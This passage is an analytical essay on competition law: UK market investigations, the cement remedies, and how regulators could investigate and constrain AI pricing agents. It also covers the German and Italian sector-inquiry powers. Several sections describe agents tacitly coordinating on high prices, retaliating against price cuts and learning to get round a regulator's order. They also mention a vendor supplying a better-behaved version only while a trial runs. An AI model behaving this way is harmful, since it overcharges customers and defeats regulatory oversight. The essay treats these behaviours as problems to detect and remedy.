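A market could therefore go through 46 months of scrutiny before the rules change, or 34 if the CMA skips the study. Many cases take less time, and the CMA tries to shorten the investigation by reusing evidence from the study. Some can take longer, because the CMA can pause the time limit for the remedies stage if a firm fails to supply information, and trials of remedies or litigation may add time.

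Forty-six months is a long time for software. Two programs that changed their prices every five minutes would do so about 400,000 times in that period, whereas agents built on GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds. The sellers would probably also have replaced their software more than once before the order took effect. An order that named a product or version would then already be out of date, so an order would last longer if it governed how often prices may change or what data sellers may share.

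### What the CMA can order

After finding an adverse effect on competition, the inquiry group must decide whether to act, and whether the CMA should act itself or recommend action to someone else, such as the government. A remedy can address the adverse effect or the resulting harm to customers, which the Act defines as higher prices, lower quality, less choice or less innovation.

Past remedies have included data sharing, price caps and forced sales. After an investigation of doorstep lending, the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, required larger lenders to share customers' payment records with credit reference agencies, so that rivals could judge new borrowers. The CMA's 2016 retail banking investigation led to Open Banking, which lets customers share their account data with other firms. The CMA also capped what Airwave, owned by Motorola, may charge for the emergency services'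 radio network. The most severe remedy is divestiture, which forces a firm to sell part of its business. In 2009 the Competition Commission told the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports, although BAA had broken no law by owning them.

A remedy must be effective and proportionate, and if several would work, the CMA must choose the least burdensome. It prefers measures that restore competition over measures that only control outcomes, because a price cap, for example, does little for innovation and can tempt firms to cut quality instead. Orders now have an expiry date by default.

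Authorities often help customers by making prices easier to compare, but this remedy could backfire in a market with pricing software. The CMA warns that publishing information can also make it easier for suppliers to coordinate. An order to post every price in one public feed would help the map sites' customers shop around, but it would also help each site's program detect a price cut sooner. An inquiry group would need to work out which effect is stronger, and this may vary between markets.

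The finding carries no penalty for the past conduct that the report describes, and it gives customers no claim for what they overpaid. Under changes made by the 2024 Act, however, the CMA can fine a firm that breaks an order up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. That firm is culpable because the order created a duty that did not exist before.

### Review by the Competition Appeal Tribunal

Anyone aggrieved by the decision has two months from the final report to challenge it in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, asking whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally on the evidence. It does not decide for itself whether the market has a problem. It can set a decision aside and send it back to the CMA, but it has said that it will not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been desirable.

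Challenges sometimes succeed. In 2009 Tesco contested the Competition Commission's recommendation that planning authorities apply a competition test before approving large new supermarkets. The tribunal agreed that the Commission had not properly weighed the test's possible costs. The Commission reconsidered the test and made the same recommendation again.

BAA's challenge shows how much time litigation can add. In December 2009 the tribunal set aside the airports decision because one panel member's outside connections created an appearance of bias. The Court of Appeal restored the decision in October 2010. In July 2011 the Commission decided that a change in government policy on new runways did not alter the case. BAA completed the sale of Stansted in 2013, almost four years after the original report.

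### The proposed single review

The January 2026 consultation proposes replacing the study and the investigation with a single review of at most 24 months. A study followed by an extended investigation can now take 36 months before drafting of an order begins, so the limit would cut at least a year from that. The law firm Paul Weiss' briefing *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* puts the typical length of a review at six to twelve months. The CMA would also have to review its remedies at least once every ten years.

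The legal test would also change. The CMA would ask whether there is an adverse effect on consumers, as it already does in market studies. A market study cannot currently end in an order, even if it finds such an effect. If the same test supported orders, the CMA could in principle correct problems that have little to do with competition between firms, though how far it could go would depend on how the law is drafted.

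The most disputed proposal would abolish the independent inquiry groups and give their decisions to a committee of the CMA's Board. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* describes the committee's members as senior board members, non-executive directors and external experts, an arrangement the CMA already uses for its digital markets work.

Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. Menon (2026), in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*, reported that day that the Bill would give the CMA's Board a role in decisions on market investigations. At the end of October the government's website still listed the consultation responses as under analysis, and in early December the Bill remained a plan. The CMA still uses the existing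 two-stage procedure.

### Objections to a power without fault

Businesses object most to the uncertainty. A firm can take legal advice, follow every rule and still be ordered to sell one of its businesses, and the definition of a feature is so broad that almost anything about a market could qualify. The CMA answers that it opens an investigation without presuming that anything is wrong, and some investigations find no problem. In 2012, for example, the Competition Commission found no adverse effect on competition in the market for films on pay television. Supporters can add that an order governs future conduct, so a firm learns what it must do before anyone can punish it for not doing it. A general ban on collusive pricing rules would give small sellers less certainty. This argument answers the objection well when an order restricts how software sets prices, but less well when it forces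 an owner to sell an airport.

A related complaint is that the CMA has too much discretion. It chooses the markets, decides whether they have a problem and designs the solution. Its remedies must be proportionate, and firms can submit their own estimates of what a remedy would cost. But the CMA does not have to quantify the benefits. It says it will consider costs and benefits "in the round", and a court will find it hard to fault such a judgement.

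Critics argue that firms which have done nothing wrong deserve an appeal in which the court can consider the merits of the case. The usual reply is that a full rehearing would add years to an already slow procedure, and that economists and judges could disagree indefinitely about how a market would look without some feature. A possible middle course is the standard the government proposed in July 2026 for appeals against sector regulators' decisions, such as price controls. According to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026), the tribunal would apply judicial review principles but also take account of the merits, to decide whether the regulator was "materially wrong". It could overturn the decision but not substitute its own. A similar standard for market investigations would give firms more protection without a full rehearing.

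Abolishing the inquiry groups would remove a safeguard at an earlier stage. The law firm Ashurst explains that the groups exist so that experienced, independent people take decisions of this importance. It also reports that the CMA's chief executive argued against them in November 2025 because they exclude the CMA's senior leaders from two of its most significant kinds of decision, although Parliament holds those leaders to account for the results. The government agrees, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under Competition Reform* lists the government's other reasons, including more consistent and predictable decisions.

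Opponents worry that people who have opened a case may be slow to admit that it is weak. Clifford Chance compares the change to a separate plan that would let the same officials open a cartel case and decide it, which the firm thinks favours efficiency over checks against confirmation bias. Opponents also worry about pressure from ministers. *Solicitors Journal* asks how insulated the CMA's decisions would remain, especially as the business secretary would gain a formal role in more of its guidance. This concern has some basis, as Lawson (2026), a web-accessibility consultant, recalls in the blog post *CMA* that ministers forced out the CMA's chair in January 2025 and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's UK business.

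Ministers also appoint the panel members, so the existing system is not fully insulated either. But panel members have eight-year terms, and nobody judges them on the CMA's overall performance or its standing with the government. Losing the groups would matter more in a market investigation than in a cartel case, where the CMA must at least prove that a firm broke a rule. A market investigation depends on judgement throughout, and the tribunal will mostly defer to that judgement. Removing the groups would therefore make the case for a stronger appeal considerably better.

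### Strategic market status

The CMA has another no-fault power, which applies to individual firms instead of markets. Under the 2024 Act, it can designate a firm as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity, and a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has nine months to decide, and does not have to show that the firm has harmed competition.

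On 16 October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) provisionally gave Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA is concerned that Microsoft makes it too difficult for customers to switch. If the designation goes ahead, the CMA can impose rules of conduct on Microsoft alone. To make deeper changes, it would have to find an adverse effect on competition, as in a market investigation.

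Designation is of little use against a harm that many small firms produce together. No petrol station has strategic market status, and a specialist supplier of pricing software is unlikely to reach the turnover threshold. Designation would be more useful if one very large developer supplied most of the country's personal agents, because the CMA could then set rules for the agents' behaviour without investigating each market in which they shop or book.

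### Harms outside the competition test

A market investigation can lead to an order only if competition is harmed, and many failures among AI agents cause other kinds of harm. Two driving systems can block an ambulance because they learned different conventions, even though they are not competing. A burst of automated selling can make a share price collapse for a few minutes without weakening competition between traders. If several recommendation systems amplify the same false rumour, the main harm is to public debate, which is not among the effects on customers that the Act lists.

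The clinic case comes closer to meeting the test. The patients' agents book two slots each, and customers' conduct can be a feature. The 30 patients turned away have less choice, which is a detrimental effect under the Act. But the double booking does not make any clinic compete less hard, so the link between the feature and the effect is missing. The Act also covers competition in acquiring services, so a lawyer might argue that the agents shut out other buyers. However, the CMA's example of harm on the buying side is the power of large supermarkets over their suppliers, and 50 patients with a spare slot each have no such power.

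The CMA takes account of externalities, which are costs or benefits that prices do not reflect. For example, booking a second slot may be free but deprive another patient of an appointment. In a market study, the CMA could find that double booking harms consumers and recommend that clinics allow one slot per patient. It could not order clinics to do so under the present law, though it might be able to under the proposed consumer test. For failures among AI agents, that change could matter more than the shorter timetable.

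## The British cement investigation and what a similar order would ask of pricing algorithms

The closest precedent for an order against algorithmic coordination is a British investigation of the cement market. In January 2014 the Competition Commission concluded that Britain's three largest cement producers were keeping prices high by coordinating. It ordered one of them to sell a plant, although it had not found a cartel.

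The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's other competition authority, had referred the markets for cement, ready-mix concrete and aggregates (sand, gravel and crushed rock) for investigation in January 2012. The European Commission was already investigating cement makers in several countries, including the UK, for possible breaches of Article 101, but closed that case in July 2015 without finding an infringement. The British inquiry did not have to find an infringement, and The Construction Index's *What is it about cement* points out that the inquiry never accused the producers of collusion.

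### Stable shares in a shrinking market

Four firms made cement in Great Britain before 2013. Lafarge was the largest, followed by Hanson, Cemex and Tarmac, which had a single plant. Independent importers' share of sales rose from 6% in 2007 to 9% in 2011. Demand fell by 36% between 2007 and 2009. Cement plants have high fixed costs, so producers with idle capacity would normally cut prices to win each other's customers.

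The Competition Commission's *Summary of provisional findings report* (2013) reports that average prices rose in real terms between 2007 and 2011, and that three of the four producers increased their margins. No producer's share of sales moved by more than four percentage points in a year. Over the whole period, Lafarge and, to a lesser degree, Hanson lost some share to Tarmac and the importers, while Cemex's share stayed fairly stable. Customers who never switched supplier paid more than those who did.

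The producers attributed their high margins during the slump to cost cuts, which would be an innocent explanation. The Commission replied that it had seen no strong evidence that competition had led them to pass these savings on to customers. It also interpreted some of the producers' internal documents as direct evidence of coordination, though the more recent documents also contained examples of real competition.

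The Commission found no adverse effect on competition in aggregates or ready-mix concrete, although the same large firms sold both. More than 200 smaller firms supplied aggregates, new firms could easily start making concrete, and margins in both markets had fallen. The presence of a few large firms was therefore not enough on its own to meet the legal test for an adverse effect.

### How producers could coordinate without an agreement

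Cement buyers negotiate prices privately, so producers could not watch each other's prices as petrol stations do. The Commission thought producers watched market shares instead. A producer that sells 300,000 tonnes when the industry sells a million has 30% of the market. If the next industry figures show that its share has fallen to 27%, it knows a rival has taken business, and it often knows which customers have left.

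Producers also sent customers letters announcing price rises. According to the Competition Commission's *Analysis of price announcements for bulk cement (CEM I)*, these usually went out at least once a year, and at least a month before the planned increase. In 2008 they went out two or three times. The letters made it easier for one firm to lead a price rise and the others to follow. They also weakened customers' resistance, since a builder who gets much the same letter from every supplier has little reason to argue with any of them.

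The producers also bought cement from one another. The Competition Commission's *Cross-sales in bulk cement* explains that these purchases could help rivals exchange information. A producer that had won a rival's customer could also make up the lost volume by buying cement from that rival, and a rival that felt cheated could take its own orders elsewhere. Importers might have undercut the producers, but the producers sometimes bought import terminals, pressed foreign suppliers not to sell to independents, or offered selective discounts to importers' customers.

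Cemex objected that nobody could have monitored or maintained the coordination the Commission described. It also pointed to Hope Construction Materials, a producer formed in January 2013 from plants that Lafarge and Tarmac had to sell before merging their British businesses. The Commission answered that coordination had already survived a collapse in demand, and that Hope had merely replaced Tarmac as the smallest producer.

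The provisional estimate of harm was about £180 million over the five years to 2011. The final estimate, in the Competition Commission's *CC to create new cement producer* (2014), was at least £30 million a year for cement, plus £15–20 million a year for ground slag, a by-product of steelmaking that replaces some of the cement in concrete. Hanson was the only British producer of ground slag.

### The four remedies

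The main remedy required Lafarge Tarmac, the merged firm, to sell one of two cement plants to a buyer that was not an existing British producer. Martin Cave, who chaired the inquiry, called a new independent producer "the only way to disturb the established structure and behaviour" in the market. The buyer could also acquire some of Lafarge Tarmac's concrete plants, provided its own operations would need no more than 15% of the cement plant's capacity. It would then have to sell most of its cement to outside customers, which would put pressure on the other producers' market shares.

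A second sale applied the same approach to ground slag. Hanson had to sell one of its plants, and Lafarge Tarmac had to supply the buyer with raw slag.

The other two remedies restricted information. Figures on British cement production could be published only after at least three months, so that a producer would take longer to notice a loss of market share. Suppliers had to stop sending general price letters. They could still warn each customer of an increase, but the letter had to state that customer's own current and new prices. A rival would therefore need to collect many letters to learn what it could previously learn from one.

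Lafarge Tarmac (2013) called the proposed remedies "extreme on any view". The Commission did not claim that the information measures would be enough by themselves, and a producer with good customer contacts could still learn a great deal.

### What became of the remedies

Hanson had started a legal challenge before the final report and dropped it afterwards. In March 2014 two other firms, Lafarge Tarmac and Hope, went to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Lafarge Tarmac contested the finding of coordination and the remedies. Hope wanted to buy the plant. The Tribunal's *Notice of application under section 179 of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2014) summarises Hope's objection that a fifth producer with a single plant would be too weak to change anything.

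The tribunal never ruled on either case, because a much larger deal led to their withdrawal. In December 2014 the European Commission allowed Lafarge's French parent to merge with the Swiss firm Holcim, on condition that Lafarge Tarmac's British business be put up for sale. The Irish company CRH bought the business on 31 July 2015, apart from the Cauldon plant and a plant in Northern Ireland. Cauldon went to the merged Lafarge and Holcim, whose subsidiary Aggregate Industries had not previously made cement in Britain. This gave Britain its fifth producer, and Hanson sold its slag plant the same day. Lafarge Tarmac and Hope then withdrew their cases and paid about £129,000 towards the authority's costs (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2015).

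The CMA replaced the Competition Commission in April 2014 and put the information remedies on hold during the litigation. *The Price Announcement Order 2016* (2016) took effect in January 2016, four years after the reference. To close some obvious ways round the ban, the order covers emails and anything else in writing, and it treats a letter that announces a price rise without giving the amount as a general announcement.

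The order on market data followed in April 2016. Because data can also travel through trade associations, the CMA obtained promises from four of them between 2016 and 2018. Even so, in 2022 it wrote to Tarmac, by then the name of CRH's business, because the company had sent one site's production figures to a trade association. Hanson broke the order less obviously, by mistakenly paying a trade association's subscription. The CMA's *letter to Hanson UK on breaches of the Cement Market Data Order* treats the payment, the invoice and the remittance advice as three breaches, because someone could have used them as a proxy for Hanson's market data.

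In November 2026 the CMA finished reviewing 31 older market remedies. It released one of the four associations from its promises but did not revoke either cement order.

It is unknown whether the remedies lowered prices. In the UK's contribution to the OECD's *Ex-Post Assessment of Merger Remedies* (2023), the CMA listed three evaluations of past market investigations, on store cards, doorstep lending and airports, but none on cement. Simply comparing prices before and after the remedies would not settle the question, because the market has changed so much. According to S&P Global, imports rose from 12% of UK cement sales in 2008 to 32% in 2024, and British producers have faced high energy costs. The investigation is therefore good evidence that an authority can act on coordination without finding a cartel, but it provides little evidence that such action works.

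### Investigating a market of pricing agents

Suppose four firms sell most of the printer ink on a large online marketplace. Each lets an AI agent set its prices, and three of the agents come from the same vendor. Since the sellers adopted the agents, the price of a cartridge that costs £15 to supply has risen from £20 to £24. Nobody has found any contact between the sellers.

An inquiry group would want much the same evidence as the Commission collected on cement. Each seller could supply its costs, its sales, every price it set and the rivals' prices its agent had received before setting it. The group would also need the agent's instructions, with all their revisions, and any notes the agent kept. The vendor could supply its code, the version of the underlying model and the default instructions it gives to new customers, and could explain whether one seller's data ever reaches another's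 agent. The marketplace has the complete price history and the rules it uses to rank search results. The group should ask for all this early and require the firms to preserve it, because vendors often replace their models.

Emails would still matter because they could show that a seller noticed its agent had ended a price war and chose not to intervene. An agent's own notes are weaker evidence, since Fish and colleagues found that rewriting them changed prices only modestly.

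The group could then test the agents in four steps.

1. Estimate from the sales records how customers respond to prices, and build a simulated market.
2. Run the four agents in it with their real instructions. If they settle far from £24, the simulation has left out something important.
3. Force one agent to cut its price for a single round. If the others respond with prices so low that they lose profit that day, and later raise them again, they are probably retaliating.
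4. Change one thing at a time. For example, hide rivals' prices from the agents, or replace one agent with a program that cares only about today's profit.

Testing the four agents together is important because the programs in the 2020 experiment had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner. The CMA might have to test its own copies of the agents, because it may not be able to make the firms run the tests.

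Suppose the agents settle at £23.80 in the simulation, and at £20.50 when they don't have access to each other's prices. The difference of about £3.30 then seems to come from their reactions to one another. If the sellers supply 100,000 cartridges a month, customers pay almost £4 million a year too much. But an agent without access to its rivals' prices can't deliberately undercut them, so £20.50 may not be the price in a well-functioning market. The finding is more convincing if adding the program that maximizes only today's profit also brings the price down to about £20.

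Real sales provide a separate check, since some types of cartridge may have only one seller with an agent, or sellers may have adopted agents at different times. If prices rose only where competing sellers all had agents, the result would match the study of German petrol stations. The sellers could still argue that agents save them money, and the group would then ask, as in the cement case, how much of the saving reached customers.

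### Sellers, vendors or the marketplace

The cement order on price letters binds every producer and importer, including firms that took no part in the coordination and firms that enter the market later. It exempts builders' merchants. An order on ink could similarly cover everyone who sells more than a certain number of cartridges, whatever software they use.

An order to the vendor would reach three sellers at once, and it would be the natural choice if the vendor used one client's private data to advise another. But it would do little if each seller could get the same result by giving a general-purpose language model a page of instructions.

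The marketplace controls how often prices can change, what the price feed contains and which offers customers see first, so a single order to the marketplace could change the conditions for every agent. However, the marketplace may earn a commission on each sale and therefore have conflicting incentives about lower prices, and sellers could move some of their trade to their own websites.

### Limits on how often prices change

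A rule that makes all sellers set their prices at the same moment removes the fast seller's advantage, but it does less to stop the threat of retaliation from discouraging price cuts, even if price changes are rare. If the two map websites set prices once a day, a site that cuts its price from £6 to £4.50 gains £4.50 and then loses £8 in a two-day price war. If they set prices once a week, the cut gains £31.50 before the other site can respond, but a two-week price war then costs £56. Both the gain and the loss are seven times larger, so the cut still loses money overall.

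A limit would have to last long enough that sellers care much less about what happens after it ends. That might work for concert tickets or fashion, which lose their value quickly, but probably not for ink. Several countries have tried limits on petrol stations, with mixed results.

### Delayed access to rivals' prices

Delay weakens retaliation more directly. If a map site learns of its rival's price cut only after two days, the cut becomes profitable, because the rival gains £9 and then loses only £8 in a two-day price war.

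There is some evidence that less price information can help customers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete firms actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that prices rose by 15–20% within a year, which they attributed mainly to weaker competition between the firms.

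Delaying market data is most promising where sellers negotiate prices in private, as the Danish firms and British cement producers did. An online shop has to show its prices to customers, and a rival's software can read the same page. If the CMA delayed an official price feed, sellers could still collect the prices themselves. They can also infer a rival's price cut from their own sales. When one map site cuts its price to £4.50, the other's sales fall from six copies a day to 4.5. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs could learn to coordinate even without observing their rival's actions. A low market price set off a temporary price war, whether a rival or weak demand had caused the low price.

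### Different vendors for rivals

If the order required the ink sellers to use different vendors, no single vendor could design all three sellers' pricing to work together. The 2020 experiment, in which trained programs were paired with new partners, suggests that the change would also disrupt coordination the agents had learned by themselves, but only until they adapted. Language-model agents may not need time to adapt, and two vendors may build their products on the same model.

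Adding an independent seller, as in the cement case, would probably help more than having an existing seller change its pricing software vendor. But the programs in the 2020 experiment still kept prices up with four sellers, so one more seller is unlikely to restore full competition.

### Marketplace rules that reward price cuts

In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest used economic theory and simulations with Q-learning programs to study how a marketplace could discourage sellers from coordinating on prices. Under the simplest rule they considered, the marketplace shows customers only the offers with the lowest prices. A seller that cuts its price then gets more customers, which makes coordination less attractive.

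Under this rule, the first seller to cut its price loses the prominent position once other sellers retaliate with even lower prices, so the price war still hurts it. The researchers therefore tested a rule that lets a seller who wins the position by cutting its price keep an advantage in later rounds, as long as its price stays low. A rival must undercut that seller by a clear margin to replace it, so retaliating costs the rival money and does little damage to the first seller.

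In the simulations, the rule with a memory disrupted the programs' ability to raise prices and greatly benefited consumers. The simple rule was less reliable, partly because customers lose some choice when the marketplace hides offers. Of the four remedies, this one has the most direct experimental support, although the experiments used simple learning programs, not language models. It also requires the marketplace to deliberately treat sellers unequally. A seller with slightly better ink at the same price might reasonably complain, and an order would need to stop sellers from winning the position with a cheap, half-empty cartridge.

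### Agents that learn their way round an order

The two-day delay made a price cut profitable for a map site only because the price war also lasted two days. If the sites' programs learn to keep the war going for three days, a cut still gains £9 but now costs £12, and the price can return to £6. Neither site would have broken the order, and nobody needs to have planned this, because programs that learn from profits tend to find whatever response keeps profits high. Sellers can produce the same result by rewriting a language model's instructions after their margins fall.

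A trial can reveal the problem before the CMA makes a remedy permanent, and the 2024 Act lets it require firms to take part in trials of some remedies. In the ink market, it could choose half the cartridge types at random, apply the new rule to those and compare their prices with those of the rest. All sellers of a given cartridge need to be under the same rule, because coordination depends on how they respond to each other, so the CMA should not divide the sellers into two groups.

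Whether a trial detects renewed coordination depends on its length. After the change of partners in the 2020 experiment, coordination took up to about 85,000 rounds to recover, which is nearly ten months for programs that set a new price every five minutes. A three-month trial could end while prices were still low, and the order would wrongly appear to have worked. Language-model agents might resume coordinating within days, in which case a short trial would be enough to show that the order had failed.

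The CMA could shorten the wait by first simulating the agents under the new rule for many more rounds than the trial would allow. It could then repeat the forced price cut. If the price has fallen but the other agents still retaliate, the lower price may not last. During the real trial, sellers would have to report any change to their software or instructions, since a vendor could otherwise supply a better-behaved version only for the trial. Even a good trial tests only the agents in use at the time. The CMA has a duty to consider whether an order needs changing when circumstances change, so an order on pricing agents should require sellers to keep the records the CMA would need to repeat the test.

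## Sector inquiries and the powers that follow them: the case of fuel prices

In a UK market investigation, the CMA can study how a market works and then order changes to it. Most other competition authorities in Europe can only study the market, through a sector inquiry that usually ends without a remedy. In 2023, Germany and Italy gave their authorities the power to order changes as well. Germany has so far used this power only on fuel, where governments have also tried simpler measures against prices that are high but lawful.

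### What the European Commission can ask

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) governs how the European Commission enforces EU competition law. Under Article 17, the Commission can open an inquiry into a sector, or into one type of agreement across several sectors, if patterns of trade between member states, rigid prices or other circumstances suggest that something may be restricting competition. It does not need to suspect any particular firm. The Commission's guide *Sector inquiries* also lists a lack of new entrants as a warning sign.

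The Commission can ask firms for information or require it by binding decision. A firm that gives false answers, or ignores a binding decision, risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover. Officials can also inspect business premises, as they did when they opened an inquiry into medicines in January 2008. The information sought must be necessary for applying Articles 101 and 102, which ban restrictive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position. The Commission could easily justify questions about pricing software in a market with few sellers, but probably not questions about why patients' agents double-book a clinic.

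An inquiry ends in a published report. According to Ashurst's *The use of sector inquiries in EU competition law*, the Commission can then open separate cases against individual firms or propose EU legislation. Its 2015–2017 e-commerce inquiry found that about half of the retailers surveyed tracked competitors' online prices, and two-thirds of those used software to do it. In 2018 the Commission fined four electronics makers €111 million for breaking Article 101 by restricting the prices that online retailers could charge. It had no similar way to deal with retailers whose software only reacted to other retailers' prices.

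### The New Competition Tool

In June 2020 the Commission proposed to close this gap with a "New Competition Tool". The tool would have let it impose remedies after investigating a market, without finding an infringement or fining anyone. It was meant partly to address tacit coordination in markets with few sellers, where algorithms make prices easier to observe. Two of the four versions the Commission put out for comment would have applied even if no firm was dominant.

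Business groups objected to remedies where no infringement had been found, and in December 2020 the Commission replaced the plan with a much narrower one in its proposal for the Digital Markets Act. Under that Act, the Commission uses market investigations mainly to decide which large platforms need special rules and to deal with platforms that repeatedly break them. It could not use these investigations against four ink sellers whose pricing agents keep prices high.

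Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended reviving the tool, partly to deal with tacit coordination. The Commission is now revising Regulation 1/2003, but the aims stated in its call for evidence (European Commission, 2025) are procedural, namely effective enforcement of Articles 101 and 102 with less administrative burden. In the call, it also planned to rely only on Article 103 of the EU treaty, which covers rules for applying those two articles. The 2020 tool would have relied on the treaty's internal-market powers as well.

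Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* describes a debate about interim measures, cooperation between authorities and access to case files. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports a timetable under which member states would not agree on the new text before 2027. The revision of Regulation 1/2003 therefore seems unlikely to create an EU-wide power over coordination without an agreement.

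### Germany's test for a malfunctioning market

The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen und anderer Gesetze* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) added section 32f to Germany's competition act. This section lets the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, impose remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a "significant and continuing malfunction of competition". The malfunction must affect a market at least as large as Germany, or several smaller ones.

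The Act gives four examples of a malfunction: market power held by one firm, barriers to entry or switching, parallel or coordinated conduct, and supply arrangements that shut out rivals. The third covers tacit coordination, so the authority would not have to prove that the ink sellers had agreed on anything. But it would have to show that the malfunction had lasted or kept recurring for three years, and there must be no sign that it will probably end within two years. A seller could argue that its vendor is about to replace the pricing agent. The authority would then need evidence that the new agent is likely to coordinate too.

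The Bundeskartellamt can use Section 32f only if its other powers seem unlikely to be enough, on the evidence available at the time. If the evidence pointed to a secret agreement between the ink sellers, the authority would normally have to bring a cartel case instead.

The available remedies include access to data, rules on contracts, open technical standards and the organisational separation of parts of a business. The authority can also ban firms from disclosing information that encourages parallel conduct, which would cover general price letters like those in the British cement market. For three years after an inquiry, it can require larger firms to notify it of even quite small takeovers, such as a major vendor of pricing software buying a small competitor.

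Divestiture has much stricter conditions. The Bundeskartellamt can order it only against a dominant firm, or a very large digital firm that it has already designated as important across markets. Milder remedies must be impossible, less effective or more burdensome for the firm. If the firm bought the business in a merger that the authorities approved, they must normally wait ten years before ordering a sale.

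The owner is also partly protected against a low price. If an auditor values a plant at €100 million, the owner need not sell it for less than €50 million. If it sells for €60 million, the owner receives an extra €20 million, half of the €40 million shortfall. The British cement producer had no such guarantee, and the Competition Commission did not need to find it dominant.

The authority aims to finish an inquiry within 18 months and to issue any orders within another 18. An appeal normally suspends a remedy. The court can examine the facts for itself, which goes further than judicial review in the UK.

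Schweitzer, a law professor who advised the German parliament on the bill, said it broke with a system that allowed remedies only after a proven infringement. That system protected each firm's freedom to act within known rules. The German government nevertheless chose to let the authority intervene based on the state of the market, as the CMA can.

### Two years on fuel wholesale

The first case began with a sector inquiry into refineries and fuel wholesalers. In *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), the Bundeskartellamt pointed out the risks of price assessments, the benchmark prices that specialist information services publish. Argus Media and S&P Global, the two services most used in Germany, base their daily figures for petrol, diesel and heating oil on trades, bids and offers that market participants report voluntarily.

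On 6 March 2025 the Bundeskartellamt opened a proceeding under section 32f. It explained that very detailed market information could help wholesalers settle tacitly on a high price, and that individual traders might manipulate the benchmark by choosing what to report (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). The inquiry had found no sign that any particular firm had broken competition law.

The authority asked the two services which companies and people reported prices to them, and the services appealed. In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ruled that they did not have to answer until it had decided their appeals. According to the law firm SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the judges questioned whether the authority could compel information at all in this type of proceeding, and whether a remedy should fall on services that do not trade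 in fuel. They also thought that protecting the services' sources, as press law requires, probably mattered more than enforcing section 32f.

By then the law had changed. War in Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and parliament passed the *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) within about two weeks. Since 1 April 2026, the Bundeskartellamt no longer has to issue a formal finding of a malfunction before deciding on remedies, and the Act no longer limits those remedies to firms that contribute significantly to the problem.

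Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, warn that the new wording could affect firms that merely operate in a badly functioning market. Both lawyers advised a major oil company on the bill, but their concern is reasonable. The authority will still have to act proportionately. They are wrong that section 32f no longer ranks below the authority's other powers, because the new text keeps that condition. In a joint statement, DIHK (2026) and other business associations objected that a package presented as a response to fuel prices would strengthen a power that applies to the whole economy.

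The new wording did not help the fuel case, because the Düsseldorf court said that its doubts also applied to the amended law. On 30 April the Bundeskartellamt suspended the proceeding. Its president, Andreas Mundt, called the delay "very regrettable" in a statement published by MLex under the title *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026). The authority took the dispute to the Federal Court of Justice, which has yet to decide which questions the authority may ask. The hearing is on 23 February 2027, according to Schebitz (2026) in *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel*. That is almost two years after the case opened and six months after the 18-month target for issuing an order, which passed in August 2026.

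The outcome also matters for pricing agents, because a software vendor whose product sets pump prices doesn't trade in fuel either. If the Federal Court of Justice agrees that the Bundeskartellamt should not impose a remedy on such an intermediary, the Bundeskartellamt may have to regulate dozens of sellers instead of one vendor. The vendor would have less protection against questions, though, because it has no journalistic sources.

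The authority has meanwhile gone back to looking for wrongdoing. The 2026 package also created section 29a, which forbids powerful refiners and wholesalers from charging prices unreasonably far above their costs and requires them to prove those costs. The government told the Bundestag that the 15-person fuel division was now concentrating on cases under this rule. According to n-tv's *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026), a Düsseldorf court confirmed in August that two refineries had to supply information for the authority's fuel-price investigation.

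### Airline pricing algorithms in Italy

Italy gave its competition authority, the AGCM, a similar power in Decree-Law 104/2023, after complaints about air fares to Sicily and Sardinia. If a sector inquiry reveals problems that distort a market and harm consumers, the AGCM can impose necessary and proportionate remedies on the firms concerned without finding an infringement. In January 2024 Italy's Council of State advised that the power applies to every industry, not just airlines.

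The AGCM had already investigated whether airlines agreed on their fares to Sicily for Christmas 2022. Trasporti-Italia's *Antitrust* reports that the AGCM found no evidence of a cartel. In November 2023 the AGCM opened a sector inquiry into the airlines' pricing algorithms. Barbano (2025) identifies this inquiry as the first under the new decree. The AGCM (2023) told parliament that it wanted to establish which corrective measures, if any, were necessary.

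The inquiry took 25 months. Besides questioning the airlines, the AGCM created fictitious customers with different devices and browsing histories to see whether they were offered different fares. It also analysed more than 20 million ticket prices and compared the island routes with similar routes elsewhere. Regulators can use this kind of test to examine what an algorithm does without access to its code.

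In its final report, *Algoritmi di prezzo nel trasporto aereo passeggeri sulle rotte nazionali* (2025), the AGCM concluded that the airlines still relied on traditional software. Managers define a set of fares in advance, and the software moves a flight from one fare to another as seats sell. Several airlines were testing AI, but only for a few routes or functions. The tests with fictitious customers found essentially no personalised fares, though some airlines showed different prices to randomly chosen customers to measure demand.

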